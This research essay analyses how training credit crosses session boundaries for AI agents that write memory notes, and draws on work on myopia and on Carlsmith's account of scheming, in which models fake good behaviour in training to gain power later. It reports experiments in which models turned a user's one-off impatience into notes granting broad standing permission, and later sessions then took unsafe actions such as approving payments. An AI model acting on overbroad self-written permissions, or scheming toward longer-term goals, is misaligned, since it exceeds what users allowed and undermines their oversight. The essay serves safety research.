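Let a single parameter θ set the probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of the log-probability with respect to θ is 1−p if the agent writes and −p if it doesn't. This is the number of notes written, 1 or 0, minus the number expected, much like the rule by which VAPS divided blame. If W is the credited reward when the agent writes and N the credited reward when it doesn't, the average update is

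p · (1−p) · W + (1−p) · (−p) · N = p(1−p)Δ

where Δ = W − N is the credited gain from writing. At p = 0.5, the factor p(1−p) is 0.25.

When only the reward from session one counts, Δ is −0.1 and the update is −0.025, so the agent learns not to write. When the rewards from both sessions count, Δ is 0.9 and the update is +0.225, so the agent learns to write, even though the note, the file and the later reader are the same in both cases.

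| Effect of the note in session one | Sessions that give credit | Δ | Average update | Probability of writing after 100 average updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.1 | First only | −0.1 | −0.025 | 13% |
| Costs 0.1 | Both | +0.9 | +0.225 | 99% |
| None | First only | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Gains 0.05 | First only | +0.05 | +0.0125 | 75% |

The last column assumes a learning rate of 1 and no random variation.

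When the note has no effect in session one, the average update is zero, and whether the model writes notes depends on other influences. It may already have the habit from earlier training, as the untrained version of MemAgent did, or it may have learned it by imitation, like the GPT-5 copy in the Memory-R1 experiments. Training on other kinds of writing can also change the same weights, and so can chance. If the reward in session one is 1 either way and the training doesn't subtract an average, writing a note raises θ by 0.5 and not writing one lowers it by 0.5. These steps cancel on average, but a particular run can drift in either direction.

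In the last row, the agent learns to write the note because doing so helps it finish session one, for instance by organizing its work. Session two benefits incidentally. Recurrent networks similarly retained information when it was useful at intermediate steps. But training then favours wording that helps in session one, which may omit what session two needs.

### How later results can leak into session one's credit

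A developer may want each session to learn only from its own results, but even a small leak of reward across the boundary can defeat this. If a share f of session two's reward enters session one's credit, Δ becomes f − 0.1, so the agent learns to write whenever f is above 0.1. If writing carries no penalty, any positive f is enough.

The table shows what four possible leaks would do to the note that costs 0.1.

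| Leak | Effect in the example | Evidence for written memory |
|---|---|---|
| A value estimate computed from the note | Δ = −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, if the estimate is accurate and undiscounted | Inferred |
| Both sessions receive their average reward | Δ = 0.9/2 = 0.45 | Pooling observed by design, and once by accident |
| A grader adds 0.3 because the note later helped | Δ = −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2 | Observed by design within a training window |
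| Selection by total reward over both sessions | Update unchanged, but frequent writers survive | Selection observed, its effect on notes inferred |

**Value estimates.** If the program treats the end of session one as an interruption of a longer task, it may add an estimate of the rewards still to come, computed from a state that includes the note. An estimate trained on later sessions would be higher when the note is there, and the difference would give the agent credit for writing it. This leak doesn't occur if the program treats the end of the session as final and sets all future value to zero. Subtracting a value estimate computed before the agent chose whether to write doesn't leak credit either, because the estimate is the same for both choices.

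OpenAI Five's value estimates carried credit for game actions in this way, but no one has isolated the same effect for notes. In MEM1, the value estimates use a context that contains the agent's notes, but the final reward reaches those notes anyway, so Zhou and colleagues' results don't show what the estimates contributed. This route also gives no credit for writing a note as long as the agent ignores it in session two, because an accurate estimate is then the same with or without the note.

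MemAgent and the 32-session experiments deliberately pool rewards to assign long-term credit. A developer could accidentally do the same by grouping linked sessions under one task and giving them a shared score. Fei and colleagues found a similar mistake in their own program. When the information linking scores to chunks was missing, a fallback gave every part of the record the same score. Training appeared healthy until they checked for the mistake. It pooled credit within a window, not between separate sessions, and they don't report how it affected what the model wrote.

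In Hy-Memory, the judge scores the first chunk's writes only after the model has written the whole window, so later writes can change the score. In ordinary use, a person or a model might grade the first session after learning how the second went, and raise the first session's score for a helpful note. Credit would then cross a real session boundary, but this is an inference.

A grader doesn't have to see the later session. Fei and colleagues' recall questions reward the model for storing facts that someone might need, whether or not a later user asks for them. A grader who adds more than 0.1 for a clear handover note, simply because it is good practice, would also teach the agent to write one. The credit then depends on what the grader expects to be useful, so notes that turn out to be useless can also receive it.

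**Model selection.** One version of the agent writes with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.6. Over both sessions, the first averages 0.36 more total reward than if it never wrote, and the second averages 0.54 more. Selecting on total reward therefore keeps the second, whereas selecting on session one alone would keep the first.

Krueger and colleagues observed selection producing far-sighted behaviour in simple learners, but those learners kept no notes. In the Memory-R2 experiments, Yan and colleagues chose the best saved model at each stage by its results on a separate multi-session conversation. This selected models by their long-term memory, but the training rewards already covered the long term, and Yan and colleagues didn't measure what the selection added.

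Hy-Memory uses a different kind of selection. It chooses the best bank and copies the notes from that attempt into the next window, without changing the model's weights. Later windows start from better notes, but the choice itself doesn't make the model more likely to write such notes again.

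## How far the precedent applies to AI systems that write their own memory

An agent that reads its old notes at the start of a session and writes new ones at the end resembles a recurrent network that passes its state from window to window. *LLM-as-RNN* (Lu, Tamo and colleagues, 2026) builds on this resemblance by using a text summary as a language model's hidden state. After each prediction, the model receives feedback in words, which may include the correct answer, and rewrites the summary before the next input arrives. The model's weights never change, so no gradient trains how it writes or reads the summary.

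One task was to predict the main diagnosis at a patient's next hospital visit. Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, was right 64% of the time with the summary, 45% with the whole history in its context, and 34% with only the latest visit. The feedback may account for part of the gain. A recurrent network with random weights would need at least a trained readout to do anything similar.

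### Comparing hidden state and written memory

| Property | Hidden state | Written memory | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Usually fades | Stays the same until something rewrites it | Bounds that rely on decay don't transfer |
| Form | A fixed list of numbers, hard to interpret | Text, often long, that people and other models can read | People can inspect and edit what crosses the boundary |
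| Source of the skill | Training on the task | Pretraining and instructions, before any training on the task | Useful writing can occur without credit |
| Weights | The same at every step | Usually the same model writes and reads | Training on one session can change writing in another |

The bounds on gradient bias rely on the effect of an old state fading, but a file that nobody edits can have the same effect in every later session. Suppose a note on how to run a project's tests adds 0.1 to the reward in each of the next 100 sessions, or 10 in total. Crediting the note with the reward from only the first five sessions would capture 5% of that total. If the benefit shrank by a factor of 0.9 per session, the first five sessions would capture 41% of the total. Training across a few more sessions may therefore recover much less of the missing credit for a note than slightly lengthening the window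 does for a fading state.

A text memory that a model keeps rewriting can lose information much as a hidden state does, while an unedited log keeps it. Shen and Li (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*, had an agent play text-based cooking games with a 128-token memory that a language model rewrote at every step. The facts the agent needed took up only about 47 tokens, and with a correct list of them it won nearly every game. With memories written by prompted language models, it won at most 17%. Its decisions were also worse than they would have been with a summary written in hindsight, and this loss more than tripled when the needed fact was ten or more steps old instead of four or fewer. The models had only 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may retain facts for longer.

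Because notes are readable, a developer can check what one session passes to the next, but this check may not show whether later sessions will act safely. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave language models minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the model then wrote a note for later sessions. Of 599 notes, 93% gave broader permission than the user had. The breadth of the notes did not consistently predict how often models that read them acted unsafely, so Liang and colleagues conclude that auditing the text alone is not enough.

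### What a pretrained model already knows about notes

The recurrent networks in the grammar experiments started from random weights and had to learn both to encode the first letter and to read that code later. A pretrained language model was trained on many diaries, handover notes and instructions to colleagues, so it can write for a later reader before any training with rewards. A recurrent network's failure to store information without credit is therefore weak evidence that a language model will fail too.

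*The Memory Trap* found this habit in five Claude models from Anthropic. Between 69% and 94% of each model's notes stated a standing rule for future sessions, although the user had only been impatient with one request. The models had a memory tool, which encourages notes of this kind. The experiment didn't examine how the models had acquired the habit, and Anthropic may well have trained them to use such tools.

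A model can know what notes are for and still write poor ones. In *Learning What to Remember*, Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026) had one model, the writer, read scientific papers in chunks and maintain a memory of up to 256 tokens. A second, fixed model used the memory to extract information. Before training, the writer's notes gave an F1 score of 37.8 for identifying the important entities in a paper, slightly below the 39.2 from direct reading with no memory. Tang and colleagues then trained the writer by crediting each rewrite of the memory for its effect on the current chunk and all later ones. The score rose to 51.3, and the average memory shrank from 202 tokens to 43. Credit for later use mainly taught the writer to be selective, which pretraining had not done.

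Unlike a small recurrent network, an AI system that writes its own memory can be given instructions about what to keep, and these can sometimes substitute for training the writer. In the cooking games, a hand-written rule required the writer to keep the locations of food, tools and appliances, and the layout of the rooms. The rule reduced the loss from poor memories even over long delays, where training the writer did not reliably help.

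In both kinds of system, the same weights read and write the memory, so training a model to read can change what it writes. A language model that learns to follow notes in one session may write different notes in another, much as a recurrent network trained on inherited states changes what it stores. A language model also learns from writing that resembles notes, such as summaries and code comments, so a reward for clear comments might improve its handover notes even if no reward crosses between sessions. Tang and colleagues avoided the link from reading to writing by training only the writer. Its notes also worked for other reader models without further training, whereas one network's hidden state would normally be unusable by another.

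### When the designer wants the learning to fail

Most engineers who study truncated gradients want long-range learning and treat its absence as a defect. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) trains an agent that carries a short vector summary from one segment of its experience to the next. Each update replays complete tasks and backpropagates through every summary, so the gradient from each loss reaches every earlier write. Yan and colleagues likewise describe assigning credit fairly across sessions as a fundamental challenge for agents with memory.

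A designer of myopic systems may want the opposite. Krueger and colleagues point out that hiding an incentive can be useful, for instance to keep a recommender from learning to manipulate its users. An agent that writes notes would, under the same approach, do each session's work well but have no trained reason to sacrifice any of it for results in later sessions.

Shen and Li trained a memory writer by scoring each candidate memory on the decisions it supported over as many as 40 later steps. Before each decision, the current writer put the candidate through its usual rewrites. Training raised the share of games won from 3.3% to 10.4% when facts were needed soon, but gave no reliable gain when they were needed after a long delay. The writer tended to drop a recipe needed later within a few rewrites, so a candidate that had originally included it scored no better than one that hadn't. When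 candidates differed in how much of the recipe they contained, the more complete one scored higher 28% of the time and the less complete one 29%.

Shen and Li want an agent that remembers, so they see this result as a failure of credit assignment, but it is a partial success for someone who wants training to give the agent no reason to prepare for distant steps. The success is partial because it depended on the agent forgetting, and the same score could reward long-range preparation in an agent that wrote better memories. The grammar experiments can also be read both ways. A network carried the first letter across the clause in 75% of tests, which is too unreliable for a good memory but also shows that the one-step gradient doesn't reliably prevent long-range storage.

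Krueger and colleagues caution that removing an incentive for a behaviour doesn't prohibit it. Even with the cut, the behaviour can still occur incidentally, like the note in the two-session example that doesn't reduce reward.

### Influence, reward and aim

Three claims about a note are easy to run together. The first two are about a causal path and a credit path, and the third goes beyond both:

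- *The note influences a later session.* This requires a causal path from the note to that session.
- *Training rewards that influence.* This requires a credit path from the later session back to the writer.
- *The system aims at the influence.* To test this, see whether it gives up something now to affect the later session, and whether it stops when it learns that nobody will read the note.

Liang and colleagues tested the first claim. They gave models simulated high-stakes tasks, such as approving a large payment, with and without the notes from the coding chores. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in fewer than 1% of runs. With notes, the rates rose to 66–81% for Sonnet and 35–58% for Opus, depending on the set of tasks. Raw transcripts of the same chores raised the rates to 10–60%, so some of the harm came from how the models applied old information,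 regardless of how they had worded it.

This is strong evidence of influence, but it doesn't support the other two claims. The experiment didn't train the models, and it offers no sign that they wrote the notes to bring about unsafe payments. A broad note can change many later sessions even if the model that wrote it didn't plan for that.

An agent can also be rewarded for something it does not aim at. The agents that learned to cooperate under population-based training pursued an incentive, as Krueger and colleagues define the term. But a policy with a single parameter cannot represent the next step, so those agents could not have had the next step as a goal in the ordinary sense.

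Notes that mention the future are weak evidence of an aim. In *HELLO.md*, Karpathy (2026) published a greeting to "a later version of me" that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote when asked to be free in a directory on his computer. We can't tell from the text which part of the model's training caused it to write this.

### The case that training gives no push past the boundary

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later. Much of the answer depends on what counts as an episode. The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit a developer chooses to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Carlsmith notes that if training runs from January 1 to July 1, no gradient can depend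 on anything that happens after July 1, so the incentivized episode can't exceed six months and may be far shorter.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. One episode can span several transcripts, and one transcript can contain several episodes. Two sessions with a pooled score are therefore a single episode, even if the agent starts the second with an empty context. Any of the leaks through rewards described earlier would extend the episode in the same way.

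The best argument on this side is that a gradient can't reflect results that aren't used to compute it, and that it discourages any behaviour that lowers reward within the episode. Carlsmith's example is an agent that each day can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Simple policy-gradient training on each day's reward should teach it to take the point, as Krueger and colleagues found in a similar game.

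Carlsmith raises a doubt about this. An agent that has just received 10 points does better than expected whatever it does, so training might reinforce the giving that led to the gift. A short calculation suggests that it would not, at least with the simplest policy gradient. Suppose the agent gives half the time and half of its days start with a gift, so its average reward is 5.5. On a day with a gift, giving earns 10, which is 4.5 above average, and taking earns 11, which is 5.5 above. Giving then pushes the agent toward giving with a strength of ½ × 4.5 = 2.25, and taking pushes it away with a strength of ½ × 5.5 = 2.75. The average push is −0.25, and it is the same on a day without a gift, so the agent learns to take the point.

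The gift cancels out because it arrived before the choice and is the same for both options. Tang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for written memory. The old memory's value adds noise to the credit for a rewrite but doesn't change the average update. Success that comes from a good inherited note should therefore not, on average, reinforce writing notes.

This doesn't hold for every learning method. In the comments on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019), a post about AI systems that only answer questions, Ofer proposed a method that scrambles all of a model's parameters whenever it fails an episode and otherwise leaves them alone. Run for long enough, this method should settle on a model that succeeds in every future episode, including by making later episodes easy. The method uses only the current result,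 but models that set up their own later success survive longer. Ofer first took this as a reason to worry about training in general. Dai replied that online gradient descent, which updates the model after each episode, should move away from parameters that raise the present loss to lower a future one. Ofer accepted this for gradient descent but thought the worry might still apply to evolutionary methods. Paul Christiano added that most commonly used algorithms are known to optimize reward within each episode, at least roughly.

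### The case that longer goals can arise anyway

The other side can accept all of this, because training that doesn't push a model toward longer-term goals doesn't necessarily push it away from them. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a model is rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It could learn to want coins within ten minutes or coins over all time, and both goals earn the same reward as long as they lead to the same actions. A goal may also have no time limit by default. A model with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem might still want someone to solve it after the five minutes are up.

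In the exchange under Dai's post, Evan Hubinger argued that agents with longer goals might be easier for training to find. Dai objected that a model probably has parameters that control how far ahead it looks, so gradient descent would keep shortening that horizon until it extended only to the end of the episode. Hubinger answered that reinforcement learning uses a discount factor within an episode but none between episodes. An agent whose actions affect later episodes might keep applying the discount it had learned. With a discount of 0.99 per step, for example, an agent at the last step of a session would value the first reward of the next session at 99% of the same reward received immediately.

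Much of this disagreement depends on whether pursuing the longer goal reduces reward during training. If the model with the mathematics problem spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve it someday, it loses reward, and training discourages the letter. In the two-session example, session-limited training likewise discouraged the note that reduced the first session's reward, but not the note that left it unchanged. Gradient descent can therefore remove behavior that sacrifices current reward to help later sessions, while leaving alone a goal that has never conflicted with current reward. A developer could create that conflict by including training sessions in which helping a later session reduces the current session's reward.

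Simplicity doesn't clearly favour the longer-term goal either. According to Redwood Research, a model that pursues only the reward on its current episode also has a single goal that works everywhere in training. A model with a distant goal has to reason that earning reward now serves that goal, and check whether another strategy would serve it better. If training never uses that check, the circuitry for it may gradually disappear.

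Developers may also create longer-term goals on purpose. Waiting a year to measure the profit from an agent's decisions is too slow for training, so a developer might reward decisions that look likely to be profitable. Carlsmith observes that the agent might then learn to care about long-term profit or only about impressing the evaluator. Similarly, if a grader rewards a clear handover note without seeing the next session, the agent might learn to care about how that session goes or only about impressing the grader.

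### Which parts the experiments bear on

The evidence is strongest for the claim about direct pressure. Simple policy-gradient agents learned to defect when only the immediate reward counted, and myopic transformers failed to compute the sines that only later positions needed. Both results come from small systems with clean boundaries. The small myopia gap on ordinary text suggests that a network can seem to prepare for later tokens when it has learned only what helps with the current one.

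Experiments also confirm some of the indirect routes. Population-based training and a few runs of Q-learning produced cooperation that the immediate reward discouraged, and shared weights produced features at positions where they had no local use. Neither the cooperation nor the features show that training can produce a goal about later sessions.

*The Memory Trap* comes closest to testing whether goals lose their time limits. In one version of the chores, users asked the model to prioritize speed on the task at hand. A judge model classified between 77% and 99% of each model's notes as recording a lasting goal, and only 32 of 575 notes tied the goal to that task. Language models readily turn a one-time request into a general aim when they write it down. But this happened in text, not in the weights, so it is only suggestive evidence about the goals that training produces.

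None of these experiments trained a language model with rewards that stopped at the end of each session and then measured what it would give up to help the next session. Such a test would need to vary how much the model has to give up, since the two sides disagree most about what happens when it has to give up nothing.
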